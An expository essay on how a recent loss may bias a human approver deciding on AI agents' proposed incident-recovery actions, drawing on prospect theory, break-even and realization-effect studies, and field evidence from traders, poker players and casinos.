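# Prior losses, break-even seeking and the approval of risky recovery actions

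## The choice an approver faces after something has gone wrong

A recent loss can change how people choose. Some take a gamble they would normally refuse because it could win everything back. Others keep paying for a failing project because they have already spent so much on it. Psychologists and economists have studied both behaviors for decades, mostly with laboratory lotteries, gamblers and investors. A *prior loss* is one that someone has already suffered before making the current choice. The *break-even effect* is the extra appeal of an option that offers a chance to win the whole loss back. Thaler and Johnson (1990) reported this effect from experiments with real money in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*.

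A similar choice now arises in running large computer systems. When a service fails or data goes missing, an AI agent works out what happened and proposes a *recovery action*, a step meant to undo or stop the damage, such as restoring from backup, rolling back to an earlier version or making a repair in place. A person, the *approver*, must accept or reject the proposal before the agent carries it out. The approver therefore decides after a loss has already occurred. It is uncertain whether the findings about gamblers apply to approvers, because there is little direct evidence and most of the case rests on inference from gambling and investment studies.

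### How approval works

Site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline of keeping large online services running, began at Google more than twenty years ago. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe how Google now gives parts of that work to AI agents. They grade each arrangement by what the agent may do without a person.

| Level | Investigates | Approves | Carries out | Handles novel, multi-step incidents |
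|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | System | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial autonomy | System | Person | System | Person |
| L3, high autonomy | System | System | System | Person |
| L4, full autonomy | System | System | System | System |

The approver works at level 2, where the system finds the fault, devises the fix and can execute it, but a person must explicitly approve the plan first. Google's agent for production alerts, AI Operator, works at level 2 for critical operations and at level 3 for minor incidents. If an agent requests permission to act alone during an incident and the control software detects a raised risk score or an abnormal state in production, the software downgrades the request to level 2 and sends it to a human engineer.

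Approvers see the critical, risky and unusual incidents rather than a representative sample, so if a prior loss does distort judgement, it does so where a bad decision would do the most harm. They may also see several proposals in a row. After each fix, AI Operator waits for a set period, and if the incident is still going on, it investigates again and draws up a new strategy. An approver looking at the second proposal may therefore have approved the first and seen it fail.

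Commercial products work in much the same way. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells an Ops Agent that proposes the exact operation, its target and the steps for reversing it, and runs nothing until the customer approves. AWS's *Document history* lists manual pages added on 2 December 2026 about running a mitigation plan one stage at a time, stopping it and rolling back its changes. An approver can therefore have to decide whether to continue a plan that is already partly carried out.

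Microsoft's agent for its Azure cloud has a Review mode, in which it asks before changing infrastructure, and an Autonomous mode, in which it acts and reports afterwards. In a sample request in Microsoft's *Run modes*, an application is slow because of high memory use, and the agent proposes to restart it. The request includes a note about 30 to 60 seconds of possible downtime and two buttons, Approve and Deny. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, but Autonomous is the default for incident response plans, so a customer may have no approver until someone changes the setting.

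The sample request contains only one action, which matters because a gamble looks different alone than it does next to a safer plan. In *AI in SRE*, a short introduction to the Google paper of the same name, Malesevic and Heiser require agents to explain which options they considered and rejected, so the approver can at least compare those options with the proposed action.

### A worked case

An incident has made 100 units of data unavailable. One damaged copy survives, and there are two ways to use it. Plan A copies out whatever is still readable and restores 55 units for certain. Plan B repairs the copy in place, with a 0.5 probability of restoring all 100 units and a 0.5 probability of ruining the copy and restoring none. Either plan uses the copy up, so the team can run only one of them. The agent proposes plan B. If the approver rejects it, the team runs plan A.

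The expected recovery is the average result over many such incidents, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

- Plan A: 1 × 55 = 55 units
- Plan B: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 units

Approving plan B gives up 5 units on average. This margin is deliberately narrow. Plan B would match the alternative on average if its chance of success were 0.55, and no real approver knows such a chance to within five percentage points. Someone who picks plan B in a real incident may believe the repair is more likely to work than the agent estimates, and an outside observer will struggle to tell that belief from a desire to recover the whole loss.

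The plans differ far more in spread than in average. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance between the possible results and their mean. Plan A has only one possible result, so its variance is 0. Plan B's variance is 0.5 × (100 − 50)² + 0.5 × (0 − 50)² = 2,500, and its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 50 units. Plan B is a *high-variance plan*, meaning that its possible results lie far apart. High variance is not a fault in itself. A repair that worked with probability 0.6 would have nearly the same variance, 2,400, but its expected recovery would be 60, which is higher than plan A's.

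A plan's outcomes can also be lopsided, which *skewness* measures. For a plan that restores everything with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, skewness equals (1 − 2*p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Plan B, an even bet, has a skewness of 0. A long shot with a 0.1 chance usually fails and occasionally restores everything, and its skewness is about +2.7. A repair with a 0.9 chance usually works and occasionally restores nothing, and its skewness is about −2.7. *Closing a mental account* (Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2020) found that participants offered long shots staked more while their earlier gains and losses were still open than after the experimenters had settled them. It found no statistically significant difference for even or negatively skewed bets.

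All of this assumes that each unit is worth the same, which may be false. If the data is a ledger that nobody can use until it is complete, 55 units may be worth very little and plan B is the sensible choice. If the readable part holds the records that customers need today, plan A is better by much more than 5 units. Plan B is better whenever 55 units are worth less than half of what 100 are worth. Choosing plan B can therefore be reasonable, but it would be a mistake to choose it because 100 units have already been lost, when the same person, facing the same possible futures without that loss, would have chosen plan A.

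### Which past losses ought to count

According to normative theory, the theory of how people ought to choose, a decision maker should consider only incremental outcomes, as Thaler and Johnson put it: what the present choice will add or take away. The standard formal version is expected utility theory. Kahneman and Tversky, in *Prospect Theory*, set out its rule in 1979 before going on to criticise the theory. A person whose assets are *w* should accept a gamble with possible results *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ if

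U(*w* + *x*₁, *p*₁; … ; *w* + *x*ₙ, *p*ₙ) > u(*w*),

that is, if holding the assets together with the gamble is worth more than the assets alone. The past enters only through *w*, the position in which the person now stands. How they came to stand there appears nowhere.

A prior loss can matter a good deal under this rule, but only by changing what can still happen, what resources remain or what the approver knows. Suppose the worked case began with two damaged copies. The team could try the repair, plan B, on one copy and, if it failed, run plan A on the other, for an expected recovery of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 55 = 77.5 units. Approving the repair would then be clearly right. If an earlier failed attempt had wiped the second copy, plan B's expected recovery would fall back to 50 units, against 55 for plan A, and the approver would be right to refuse the repair. The loss properly makes the approver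 more cautious because no backup remains if the repair fails.

Hours already spent, by contrast, do not affect the comparison. If the team has put six hours into preparing plan B, those hours are gone whichever plan the approver picks, and plan A keeps its lead of 5 units. They are a *sunk cost*, meaning money, time or effort already spent that no present choice can recover. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guidance on appraising public spending, tells officials to leave sunk costs out of an appraisal because they should not affect decisions about what to do next.

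HM Treasury adds that officials should still consider the opportunity cost of continuing to use things they have already paid for, since they might sell them or put them to another use. In an incident, the spare servers that the team set up for plan B cost nothing more to buy, but they cannot carry customer traffic while the repair occupies them. The approver also has to separate the six hours of effort from what it built or revealed. The effort itself should count for nothing, but its results may count for a lot. If plan B is now ready to run in ten minutes and plan A would take four hours, the approver should weigh that future difference. If the team spent those hours watching the repair tool fail on similar files, 0.5 is too generous an estimate and plan B falls further behind.

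### Where the counting starts

The normative rule uses final positions, but people often think in terms of changes. They count an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a *reference point*. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) therefore plotted how people value outcomes against gains and losses rather than total wealth. The worked case has two natural reference points, the state before the incident and the damaged state the team is now in.

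| Result | Units back in service | Counted from before the incident | Counted from the damaged state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A (certain) | 55 | Loss of 45 | Gain of 55 |
| Plan B works (0.5) | 100 | No loss | Gain of 100 |
| Plan B fails (0.5) | 0 | Loss of 100 | No gain |

Both right-hand columns show the same results. An approver who counts from before the incident sees plan A as a certain loss and plan B as the only chance of ending with no loss. If the approver counts from the damaged state instead, plan A looks like a sure gain and plan B like a gamble for a bigger one.

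One proposal is that a person moves from one column to the other when the loss is closed. In Merkle and colleagues' model, people keep a *mental account*, a private tally of gains and losses, for a single venture such as an evening at the casino or one shareholding. The tally starts at zero and returns to zero when the person *realizes* the result. They use the economist Alex Imas's definition of realization, the transfer of money or something else of value from one account to another. An *open loss* (or "paper" loss) is one that the person can still win back within the same episode, like a fallen share that an investor has not sold. A *settled loss* (or "realized" loss) is one that the person has paid and closed.

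During the incident the approver counts a loss of 100, and only plan B can bring it to zero. Suppose instead that the company declares the data gone, compensates its customers and closes the incident, and that a week later an engineer finds the damaged copy in a storage room. The approver faces plans A and B again with the same numbers, but now counts from zero and sees anything the team restores as a gain.

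The parallel is imperfect because settling a loss in the laboratory means that the experimenter collects the money, whereas an engineer can mark an incident as closed without any money changing hands. The parallel therefore assumes that closing the incident has the same psychological effect as settling the loss.

### Appetite for risk and attachment to a plan

A loss could distort an approver's judgement by increasing their appetite for risk, but experiments disagree about whether losses have this effect. Thaler and Johnson found a *house money effect*, a greater willingness to take risks after a gain as long as only the gain is at stake. After a loss, according to the summary of their results in *Effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking*, people mostly became less willing to gamble, except when the gamble could cancel the loss. Some other researchers found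 more risk-taking after losses, and others found less. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, tried to reconcile these findings by distinguishing open losses from settled ones, with people taking more risk after an open loss than after a settled one.

The other possible error is to keep putting resources into a failing plan because of what has already been invested in it, which researchers call *escalation of commitment*. (Incident responders also say "escalate" for passing a problem to someone more senior, which is unrelated.) The failing plan need not be a gamble. Suppose the team has spent its six hours on plan A, the copying has gone badly, and the plan now looks set to save 30 units rather than 55. Plan B, at an expected 50, is now the better choice. Attachment to the work already done would make the approver more likely to stay with plan A, while the wish to win everything back would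 make plan B more attractive.

If the six hours had gone into plan B, both pulls would favor the same option, and an observer could not tell which one moved the approver. The same problem arises when a staged plan stalls at the third of five stages, because carrying on means both taking the gamble and sticking with the plan. To separate the two, an experimenter has to vary the loss while holding past effort fixed, or vice versa. Approval complicates this further because the agent may have done all the work, and the approver may have invested only an hour of attention and one earlier click on Approve.

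## The view that losses draw people to options that could restore what was lost

Some people who generally dislike risk will still gamble when they are behind. The most developed explanation is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky built to describe the choices people actually make. It replaces the expected utility rule with two functions, one that turns gains and losses into subjective value and another that turns probabilities into the weights people seem to give them.

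### How prospect theory values plans A and B

Tversky and Kahneman gave both functions a precise form in a 1992 paper, *Advances in Prospect Theory*. The value of an outcome *x*, counted from the reference point, is

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for a gain, and

*v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for a loss.

Because the exponent is below 1, each further unit matters a little less than the one before. Losing 100 units feels about 1.84 times as bad as losing 50, so an even chance of losing 100 feels slightly better than a sure loss of 50. This makes people seek risk when they face losses. The same curve makes them cautious about gains, since gaining 100 feels less than twice as good as gaining 50. The multiplier of 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that a loss hurts a little more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases.

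The weight of a probability *p* is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*c* / (*p*^*c* + (1 − *p*)^*c*)^(1/*c*),

where *c* is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Small probabilities get too much weight, so a 0.1 chance of a gain counts as about 0.19. Middling and large probabilities get too little, and an even chance counts as 0.421 for a gain and 0.454 for a loss. All these parameters are medians from a small group of graduate students choosing between money gambles, so they are a rough guide to anyone else.

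Counted from before the incident, plan A in the worked case is a sure loss of 45 units and plan B an even chance of losing all 100:

- Plan A: −2.25 × 45^0.88 = −64.1
- Plan B: 0.454 × (−2.25 × 100^0.88) = 0.454 × (−129.5) = −58.8

Plan B is less bad, so an approver who counts this way approves the repair. Counted from the damaged state, the same plans are gains:

- Plan A: 55^0.88 = 34.0
- Plan B: 0.421 × 100^0.88 = 0.421 × 57.5 = 24.2

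Now the approver clearly prefers plan A, although the copy, the repair tool and the odds have not changed. An approver who cares only about average recovery prefers the repair once its chance of working exceeds 0.55. With these parameters, that threshold is about 0.78 for an approver who measures gains and losses from the damaged state, and only about 0.44 for one who measures them from before the incident.

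The preference for plan B is fragile, though. Loss aversion doesn't contribute to it, because the 2.25 multiplies both plans. The curve alone isn't enough either, so the preference depends on the approver underweighting an even chance of total loss. If the approver gave that chance its true weight of 0.5, plan B would be worth −64.7 against −64.1 for plan A, and the approver would narrowly prefer plan A. Even with the underweighting, the approver would prefer plan A if it restored 60 units instead of 55. The theory predicts that someone counting from before the incident will give up some expected recovery for a chance to get everything back, but not that they will take every gamble.

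Loss aversion matters again if the approver starts to think of plan A's 55 units as already safe. Plan B then becomes an even chance of gaining 45 units or losing 55, with a value of about −22.7, compared with 0 for plan A. An agent that reports "55 units recoverable" before proposing the repair might therefore get a different answer from one that first reports the 100 missing units, although nobody appears to have tested this on real approvers.

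Later work gives the general theory good support. According to Columbia Public Health's *Global Study Confirms Influential Theory Behind Loss Aversion*, researchers repeated the 1979 questions with 4,098 respondents in many countries, and about 90% of the tests of the theory's main contrasts replicated. The preference for gambling over a sure loss is one of the less well-supported parts. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, Li and Feldman offered American adults online a choice between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200, which is nearly the same choice as in the worked case when outcomes are counted from before the incident. The gamble was chosen by 56%, compared with 64% in the original study.

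### Whether an earlier loss enters the next choice

Those respondents had not lost anything yet. Both of their options were future outcomes that the question described as losses. An approver's loss has already happened, and the theory leaves open whether it still counts. Schneider, Kauffman and Ranieri (2016) point out in *The effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking* that researchers usually set the reference point at a person's current position. With that reference point, the approver would ignore the 100 missing units and choose plan A.

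Thaler and Johnson studied how people combine an earlier result with a new choice. They started from Thaler's idea of hedonic editing, which holds that people combine or separate outcomes in whatever way feels best. On the value curve, losses feel less bad when combined. A single loss of $150 has a value of −185, while losses of $100 and $50 felt separately add up to −200. If people edit this way, they should prefer to get two bills on the same day.

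Most people asked did not expect two losses to hurt less when they came on the same day. In the original results, as listed by Li and Feldman, 57% thought that someone who got bills for $100 and $50 on one day would be unhappier, and 34% thought so of someone who got them two weeks apart. For a $20 parking ticket and a $25 bill, the split was 75% to 17%. In two samples, 55% and 75% said that losing $9 hurts more after losing $30 than it does alone. So the first loss makes people more sensitive to the second, whereas hedonic editing predicts that they would fold the second into the first. The $9 result has held up well, since 86% of Li and Feldman's own respondents gave the same answer.

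Thaler and Johnson proposed a modified rule called *quasi-hedonic editing*. Under this rule, people who have had a gain treat a later loss as a reduction in their winnings, which hurts less than losing their own money. After a loss, people do not combine later losses with the first, so each hurts at full strength and they become cautious. The exception is an option that could win back the whole amount. People do combine the earlier loss with that possible win, because together they would break even.

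They tested the rule with real money. Thaler described three problems of this kind in a 1999 review, and Li and Feldman gave the same three to 504 people, using imagined winnings and losses.

| Before the choice | The gamble | The alternative | Gambled, Thaler's 1999 review | Gambled, Li and Feldman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won $30 | Even chance of winning or losing $9 | No change | 70% | 28% |
| Lost $30 | Even chance of winning or losing $9 | No change | 40% | 17% |
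| Lost $30 | 33% chance of winning $30, otherwise nothing | A sure $10 | 60% | 24% |

The 1990 paper's own figures differ slightly. *Risk aversion, gambling with the house's money, and playing long shots* (2009), a Reading the Markets blog post for traders, reports them as 77% gambling after the gain, 40% after the loss and about 70% when the gamble could cancel the loss. The three problems rank in the same order in both sets.

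Thaler and Johnson needed a new rule because, under the value function, people's choices fit neither always counting an earlier loss nor always ignoring it. For someone who has lost $30 and faces the $9 gamble, counting the loss makes refusing worth −44.9 and gambling −43.6, so they should gamble. Ignoring it makes refusing worth 0 and gambling −4.2, so they should refuse, as most people did. In the third problem, someone who ignores the loss values the sure $10 at 7.6 and the gamble at 6.7, so they should take the $10. Someone who counts it values the sure $10 at −31.4, because they would still be $20 down, and the gamble at −25.4, so they should gamble, as most people did. A rule that counts the earlier loss only when an option could cancel it explains both choices.

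A similar calculation applies to someone who has won $30. Winning another $9, counted on its own, has a value of 6.9. If they count a $9 loss as their winnings shrinking from $30 to $21, it lowers the value by only 5.4, so the gamble looks good.

Thaler and Johnson's results imply that an incident makes approvers reluctant to risk further damage unless a plan could restore everything that was lost. Someone who has just lost 100 units should find a repair unattractive if it might restore 70 of them but might also corrupt some healthy data. A repair that might restore all 100 should look better to that person than its odds justify.

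### Doubts about the three problems

Li and Feldman's replication is the much larger study, and it did not reproduce the original result for the third problem. Only 24% took the gamble that could cancel the loss, compared with a majority in the original. Respondents were reluctant to gamble throughout, including after a gain, so the drop may be due more to the imagined money or the online setting than to breaking even in particular. After a loss, respondents still gambled more often when they could get back to even (24%) than when they could not (17%).

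There is reason to doubt that a chance to break even explains this ordering, because the two problems that follow a loss also differ in their worst outcomes. In the second problem the gambler can end up $39 down, while in the third the worst result is to stay $30 down. People may accept a gamble more readily when it cannot deepen their loss. Separating the two explanations would take a gamble that could either cancel the loss or deepen it, such as an even chance of winning or losing $30. None of the three problems offers a participant who has lost nothing the choice between a sure $10 and the same chance of $30, so it is impossible to know how much of the 60% comes from the loss.

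Plan B has the same structure as the third problem. If it fails, the team has none of the data back, just as when the approver opened the request, and has lost only a copy that was already damaged. Under either explanation, the approver would therefore favor it. The explanations lead to different predictions for a repair in place on a live database, which could restore everything or take down the half that still works. Thaler and Johnson's explanation implies that the chance of full recovery would still attract the approver, while Li and Feldman's implies that the approver would hold back.

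The replication was a registered report, so reviewers accepted the plan before the researchers collected any data. *Mental accounting under the microscope* (Chambers, 2025) reports support for 11 of the 17 problems, mixed support for 3 and none for 3. The evidence for mental accounting in general looks stronger than the evidence for this one prediction. Priolo, in *The Robustness of Mental Accounting Across 21 Countries*, reports 133 successful replications out of 147 tests of individual effects. That supports the idea that people keep separate mental accounts, but it does not settle what they do when an account is negative and a gamble could bring it back to zero.

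Schneider and colleagues used a different method and also found that people take more risks amid losses. They gave 82 students a long series of choices between hypothetical even-odds gambles. For some students the series included pairs in which every outcome was a loss, and for others it included pairs in which every outcome was a gain. The researchers then compared the students' choices on a common set of 18 pairs. Students who saw the all-loss pairs took more risks on the common set, and those who saw the all-gain pairs took fewer. The difference lasted after the all-loss and all-gain pairs had stopped. This result supports the broad claim that losses push people toward risk, and it is evidence against the house money effect. It is weaker evidence for the break-even effect, because the students had no particular sum to win back. Schneider and colleagues suspect that people carry a goal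 over from one choice to the next, so that someone who has been trying to avoid losses keeps trying to avoid them.

### Traders after a bad morning

Laboratory losses are small, and participants know that the experimenter has arranged them. *Testing the House Money & Break Even Effects on Blackjack Players*, a Stanford thesis, objects on these grounds to the 1990 evidence, describing it as hypothetical surveys and small experiments that lack the realism of actual decisions. Field studies avoid this problem because the people in them have lost their own money or their employer's, but those losses are not randomly assigned.

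The best-known study, *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?* (Coval and Shumway, 2005), compares how each proprietary trader at the Chicago Board of Trade did in the morning with how much risk that trader took in the afternoon. Proprietary traders trade for their own or their firm's profit, not for clients. Those who lost money in the morning regularly took above-average risk in the afternoon. A summary by the CFA Institute (2005), a professional body for investment managers, describes the difference between morning losers and morning winners as statistically significant.

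Coval and Shumway's evidence on prices counts against the possibility that losing traders took more risk in the afternoon simply because a turbulent morning had created opportunities as well as losses. Losing traders bought at higher prices, and sold at lower ones, than had prevailed just before. If they had been responding to real opportunities, prices should have stayed near the new level, but they reversed faster than prices set by traders who had won in the morning. Other traders apparently recognized the pattern and traded aggressively against them. Losing traders were therefore paying extra to take on risk without having better information.

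The study cannot show whether the traders wanted to finish the day at zero, because anger or haste would produce the same pattern. They had also chosen their own losing positions, so some of them may have been defending an earlier judgment, a motive that Barry Staw examined in 1976 in experiments on failing investments. When a trader pays too much, others on the floor have an incentive to push the price back, but no similar correction stops a repair that an approver wrongly allows.

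### Poker players who keep playing

Online poker offers more decisions per person and a record of each one. Lambrecht (2023), in *More skill, less bias?*, bought records of two-player matches on PokerStars from November 2016 to February 2017. Both players pay an entry fee, $3.50 in the cheap matches and $60 in the expensive ones, and play until one holds all the chips. The winner takes both fees, less a small cut for the site. In ordinary cash games, a player who has just lost money to a weak opponent has a good reason to stay at the table. These matches avoid that problem because each one ends completely and the next is against someone new.

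Lambrecht studied the 200 most frequent players in each of three versions of the game, about 47,000 sessions in all. A session was a run of matches with less than an hour between them. He tested each player separately and called a player a chaser if they were less likely to stop when behind in the session than when ahead, at the 1% significance level. The site always shows the account balance, so players did not have to remember whether they were down.

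Players who chased losses were better than those who did not. They earned more and played more often, yet their profits fell by about half while they were chasing. This is hard to reconcile with either the idea that chasing is a beginner's mistake or the idea that skilled people chase because it is profitable.

Still, a poker player who chases losses plays another match that costs the same as the last and is no riskier. This is closer to an approver allowing one more attempt after a failure than to one picking plan B over plan A. Other explanations do not involve breaking even. Lambrecht mentions that professionals may set themselves an income target and stop once they reach it, which would make them look like chasers because they tend to quit while ahead. The drop in profits could come from *tilt*, which means playing badly because a loss has upset you, or from tiredness late in a long session.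 The decision to stop still depended on the running total, but these explanations change what one would expect of an approver who is calm and rested and has no daily target.

Selection is a more serious limit. Lambrecht kept only the heaviest players, partly to be sure that they stopped by choice and not because they had run out of money. People who chased badly may have given up poker before they could enter the sample. He cites a brain-imaging study by Campbell-Meiklejohn and colleagues (2008) in which people who chased without success chased less afterwards. Strong players win more often when they chase, so they are discouraged less, and experience may teach them the habit. Other evidence suggests that skilled players chase less. Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues (2019) found less chasing among people with a profitable history, and in Lambrecht's own data, players at high-stakes tables chased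 less than those at lower-stakes tables.

In earlier research on cash games, Eil and Lien (2014) also found that players took risks differently when behind, but the results for individuals depended on how long a loss was assumed to affect play. They mostly treated play as continuous if breaks were shorter than six hours. Changing that window considerably changed how they classified individual players, and further estimates suggested that many players count only fairly recent results. Players may already have accepted a loss from an hour or two earlier. An approver who signs off on a repair within minutes of an outage may therefore weigh the loss differently from one who sees the same request the next morning.

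### Bettors and the long shot

Thaler and Johnson used racetrack gamblers as one of their main illustrations. Losing bettors are known for betting on long shots late in the day. Someone who is $30 down could bet $30 on a horse at even money, but a $2 bet at 15 to 1 would win back the same $30 and add only $2 to the loss if it failed.

The value function alone doesn't quite predict this. Suppose the odds are fair, so that the favorite wins half the time and the long shot once in sixteen. For a bettor who combines all gains and losses into one total, going home is worth −44.9, the long shot −39.4 and the favorite −37.5. Both bets beat going home, but the favorite is better. The long shot catches up only if fresh losses hurt separately, as quasi-hedonic editing assumes, and then the two bets are almost level, at about −40.6 and −40.7. The racetrack habit is therefore clearer evidence of a general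 wish to break even than of a wish for long odds as such. Long odds can also attract people who have lost nothing, because people overweight small probabilities. But a taste for skewed results would not by itself produce chasing. Ebert (2020), whom Lambrecht cites, shows that people who seek skewness should keep playing when ahead and stop when behind.

Field data on bettors as a group are mixed. Suhonen and Saastamoinen (2018), whom Lambrecht cites, found that people kept taking risks after substantial losses. Schneider and colleagues cite a study of online gamblers by Ma, Kim and Kim (2014), which found that people gambled more after a win and less after a loss. Bettors can quit at any time, so records of later bets over-represent people who wanted to continue. An approver cannot walk away from an outage and so lacks one cautious option that a losing bettor has.

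Lambrecht gives three bank traders as examples of extreme risk-taking after losses. Nick Leeson lost Barings more than $1 billion, Kweku Adoboli lost UBS about $2 billion and Jérôme Kerviel lost Société Générale nearly $6 billion. These cases show that people can keep chasing losses long after anyone sensible would stop, but not how often this happens, because a trader who doubles up and gets the money back rarely makes the news.

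Comparing what people do with what they had planned gives better evidence that chasing is an error. Lambrecht reports that Heimer and colleagues (2021) found a mismatch between the risks people planned to take and the risks they took after gains and losses, and that this mismatch left them substantially worse off. If people always preferred to gamble when behind, they could have planned for it. They seem instead to have changed their minds after losing, while the loss was still open, which is when people chase according to Imas.

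## The view that losses make people cautious once the loss is settled

Some people take fewer risks after a loss, even when taking another would be profitable on average. In the 2005 paper *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues gave 19 healthy adults $20 each in play money, exchangeable for a gift certificate at the end. In each of 20 rounds, a participant could keep a dollar or hand it to the experimenter, who tossed a coin and returned $2.50 for tails or nothing for heads. Investing a dollar returned $1.25 on average, and someone who invested in every round had about a 13% chance of ending up with less than $20.

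Healthy participants invested in 61.7% of the rounds that followed a win but only 40.5% of those that followed a loss. Fifteen patients with damage to brain areas that process emotion invested in about 85% of rounds after either result. The patients finished with an average of $25.70, compared with $22.80 for the healthy group. The odds did not change after a loss, so the comparison suggests that the healthy participants held back because of how losing felt, although the groups were small.

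This fits poorly with the break-even effect. A win on the next toss would have brought a profit of $1.50, more than enough to recover a $1 loss, and Thaler and Johnson expected people who had just lost to like that kind of gamble. Merkle and colleagues list other studies that found less risk-taking after losses, including Massa and Simonov's 2005 study of investment and a 2008 study by Frino, Grant and Johnstone of traders on the Sydney futures exchange. The Sydney result is the opposite of what Coval and Shumway found among traders in Chicago.

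People also become more cautious after losing very large sums. In the British television game *The £100k Drop*, a pair of contestants receives £100,000 and must spread it over the possible answers to each of seven questions, always leaving one answer empty. They lose any money placed on a wrong answer. Mujcic and Powdthavee (2022), in *How Do Humans Respond to Huge Financial Losses?*, recorded 851 decisions by 177 pairs. A £10,000 loss in one round made a pair about 6 percentage points more likely to spread its remaining money as evenly as the rules allowed in the next. In the published version, *How do humans respond to large realized losses?* (2025), a loss of £75,000 or more raised that likelihood by 50 percentage points compared with a loss of £25,000.

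These contestants could never win the lost money back, so Thaler and Johnson's rule also implies that they should be cautious. They had another reason to spread their money, because pairs learned from a wrong answer that they knew less than they had thought. The researchers allowed for the difficulty of the questions and each pair's general ability, but not obviously for changes in how much a pair thought it knew.

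### Handing over the money

Imas's distinction between open and settled losses could reconcile these results with the evidence that people chase losses. In Shiv and colleagues' experiment, participants gave up the dollar before each toss, so every loss was settled immediately, whereas a gambler watching a balance fall on a screen has not yet handed over the money.

In Imas's first experiment, participants received $8 and could stake up to $2 on each of four lotteries. Each lottery was a die roll that paid seven times the stake if the participant's assigned number came up and nothing otherwise. After the third roll, participants in one group who had lost money physically handed it back to the experimenter, while those in the other group only learned their balance. Both groups then chose a stake for the fourth lottery.

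Imas compared the 53 participants who had lost all three times. Between the third and fourth lotteries, those who had handed over their losses cut their stake by 15 cents, while those who had not yet done so raised theirs by 23 cents. This 38-cent difference is the realization effect. Both groups had lost money in the same way and could win it back on the last roll, so the contrast isolates the effect of the handover. The game show could not do this because losses there were both settled and impossible to recover.

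The lottery returned about $1.17 on average for each dollar staked, so the people who chased their losses raised their expected earnings and the people who became cautious lowered theirs. The experiment shows that an unsettled loss can change how much risk people accept, but not that the change is for the worse.

Merkle and colleagues' model of mental accounts offers one explanation. Suppose losses count twice as much as gains, and someone who is €3 down considers staking 50 cents on Imas's lottery. Winning would bring a net €3, enough to break even.

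- If the loss is settled, the account starts again at zero. The bet is worth (1/6 × 3) − (5/6 × 2 × 0.50) = −0.33, so the person refuses it.
- If the loss is open, each euro won removes a euro of loss, so it also counts double until the account reaches zero. The bet is worth (1/6 × 2 × 3) − (5/6 × 2 × 0.50) = +0.17, so the person accepts it.

Imas's own explanation combines prospect theory with the idea that people judge the next gamble together with an open loss but separately from a settled one. Both explanations depend on what a person counts as a single account, which is hard to observe. A Chicago trader who closed a bad position in the morning has settled the loss if the account covers one trade, but still has an open loss if it covers the day. The same is true of a trader in Sydney, so the distinction does not by itself explain why the two groups behaved differently.

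### The replication

Merkle and colleagues repeated the experiment in Germany with 203 participants and stakes in euros. They chose a sample large enough to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original. Among the 115 people who had lost all three times, the groups differed by 16 cents, compared with 38 in the original, and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12).

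In the replication, people with settled losses cut their stakes by 12 cents, close to the original 15. People with open losses raised theirs by only 4 cents, which is indistinguishable from no change, and the replication's 95% confidence interval excludes the original increase of 23 cents. The replication therefore gives some support to the claim that people become cautious after a settled loss, but almost none to the claim that they take more risk after an open one. When Merkle and colleagues combined their data with Imas's, the difference between the two groups was 24 cents and clearly significant, but a good deal of that comes from the much larger effect in the original study.

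One possible reason people did not raise their stakes is that the lottery paid enough for them to break even without doing so. Someone who had lost €3 could win it back with a 50-cent bet. The experiment could therefore have recorded no chasing even among people who were trying to break even.

Settling a loss seems to have made participants more cautious than the model implied. If paying a loss closes the account, they should go back to the stake they chose at the start, but they staked 22 cents less in the last lottery than in the first, a significant difference. An approver who has just been through an incident that ended in permanent data loss may likewise be too reluctant to approve a sound repair in the next one.

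The effect was larger after gains. Among 71 participants who were ahead after three rounds, those whose winnings were still open increased their stakes by 22 cents relative to those who had received the cash (*p* = 0.03). Only 12 participants had open gains small enough to lose entirely in the last round, and 11 of them staked no more than they had won. This fits the house money effect and suggests that an open account encourages risk whether the balance is positive or negative. During an incident, an approver who has just seen one recovery step succeed may become more relaxed about the next.

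### Payments on a screen and visits to a casino

Closing an incident can work like a payout only if something weaker than cash can settle a loss. In a second, online experiment, Imas told participants that their losses would move to a different account, and also found a realization effect. Merkle and colleagues reproduced that result when they copied the design exactly, with participants typing the word "closed" to start the transfer. But the effect became fragile after modest changes to the design. Participants took more or less risk after typing the word depending on how the instructions related the last round to the earlier ones.

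Zhang, Imas and Clark (2024), in *A Clean Slate*, tried a more realistic version with 689 people who had gambled in the past year. Participants made nine bets from a $10 balance, and each bet had a one-in-three chance of paying 2.5 times the stake. After the sixth bet, some withdrew their remaining money from one simulated gambling site and deposited it in another, while the rest just saw their balance. Moving the money significantly reduced the next bet among the 227 people without gambling problems, but had no significant effect among those who had gambling problems or were at risk of them. Participants received a flat payment regardless of their balance, so the losses were simulated. Zhang and colleagues also describe a lottery-ticket experiment by Stivers and others (2020), in which people chased losses whether or not the researchers had settled them.

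Casino records show the same pattern when people gamble their own money. *The effect of paper outcomes versus realized outcomes on subsequent risk-taking* (Flepp, Meier and Franck, 2021) used individual slot-machine records from a Swiss casino and treated a loss as open until the customer left the building. The working-paper version, *The effect of paper versus realized losses on subsequent risk-taking* (Meier, Flepp and colleagues, 2020), found that customers took more risk after losing during a visit, and that the increase was greater for larger losses. Comparatively small losses from an earlier visit made no difference, while large ones made customers more cautious.

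The average loss was about 30 Swiss francs, but according to Mujcic and Powdthavee, customers became more cautious on later visits only after losing more than about 800 francs. Most customers' settled losses therefore did not change how they played later. Customers with large losses had other reasons to bet less on their next visit, because they had less money and had had time to cool off. An approver returning to work the morning after an outage has also had time to cool off, so the casino comparison cannot separate the effect of settling a loss from the effect of cooling off overnight.

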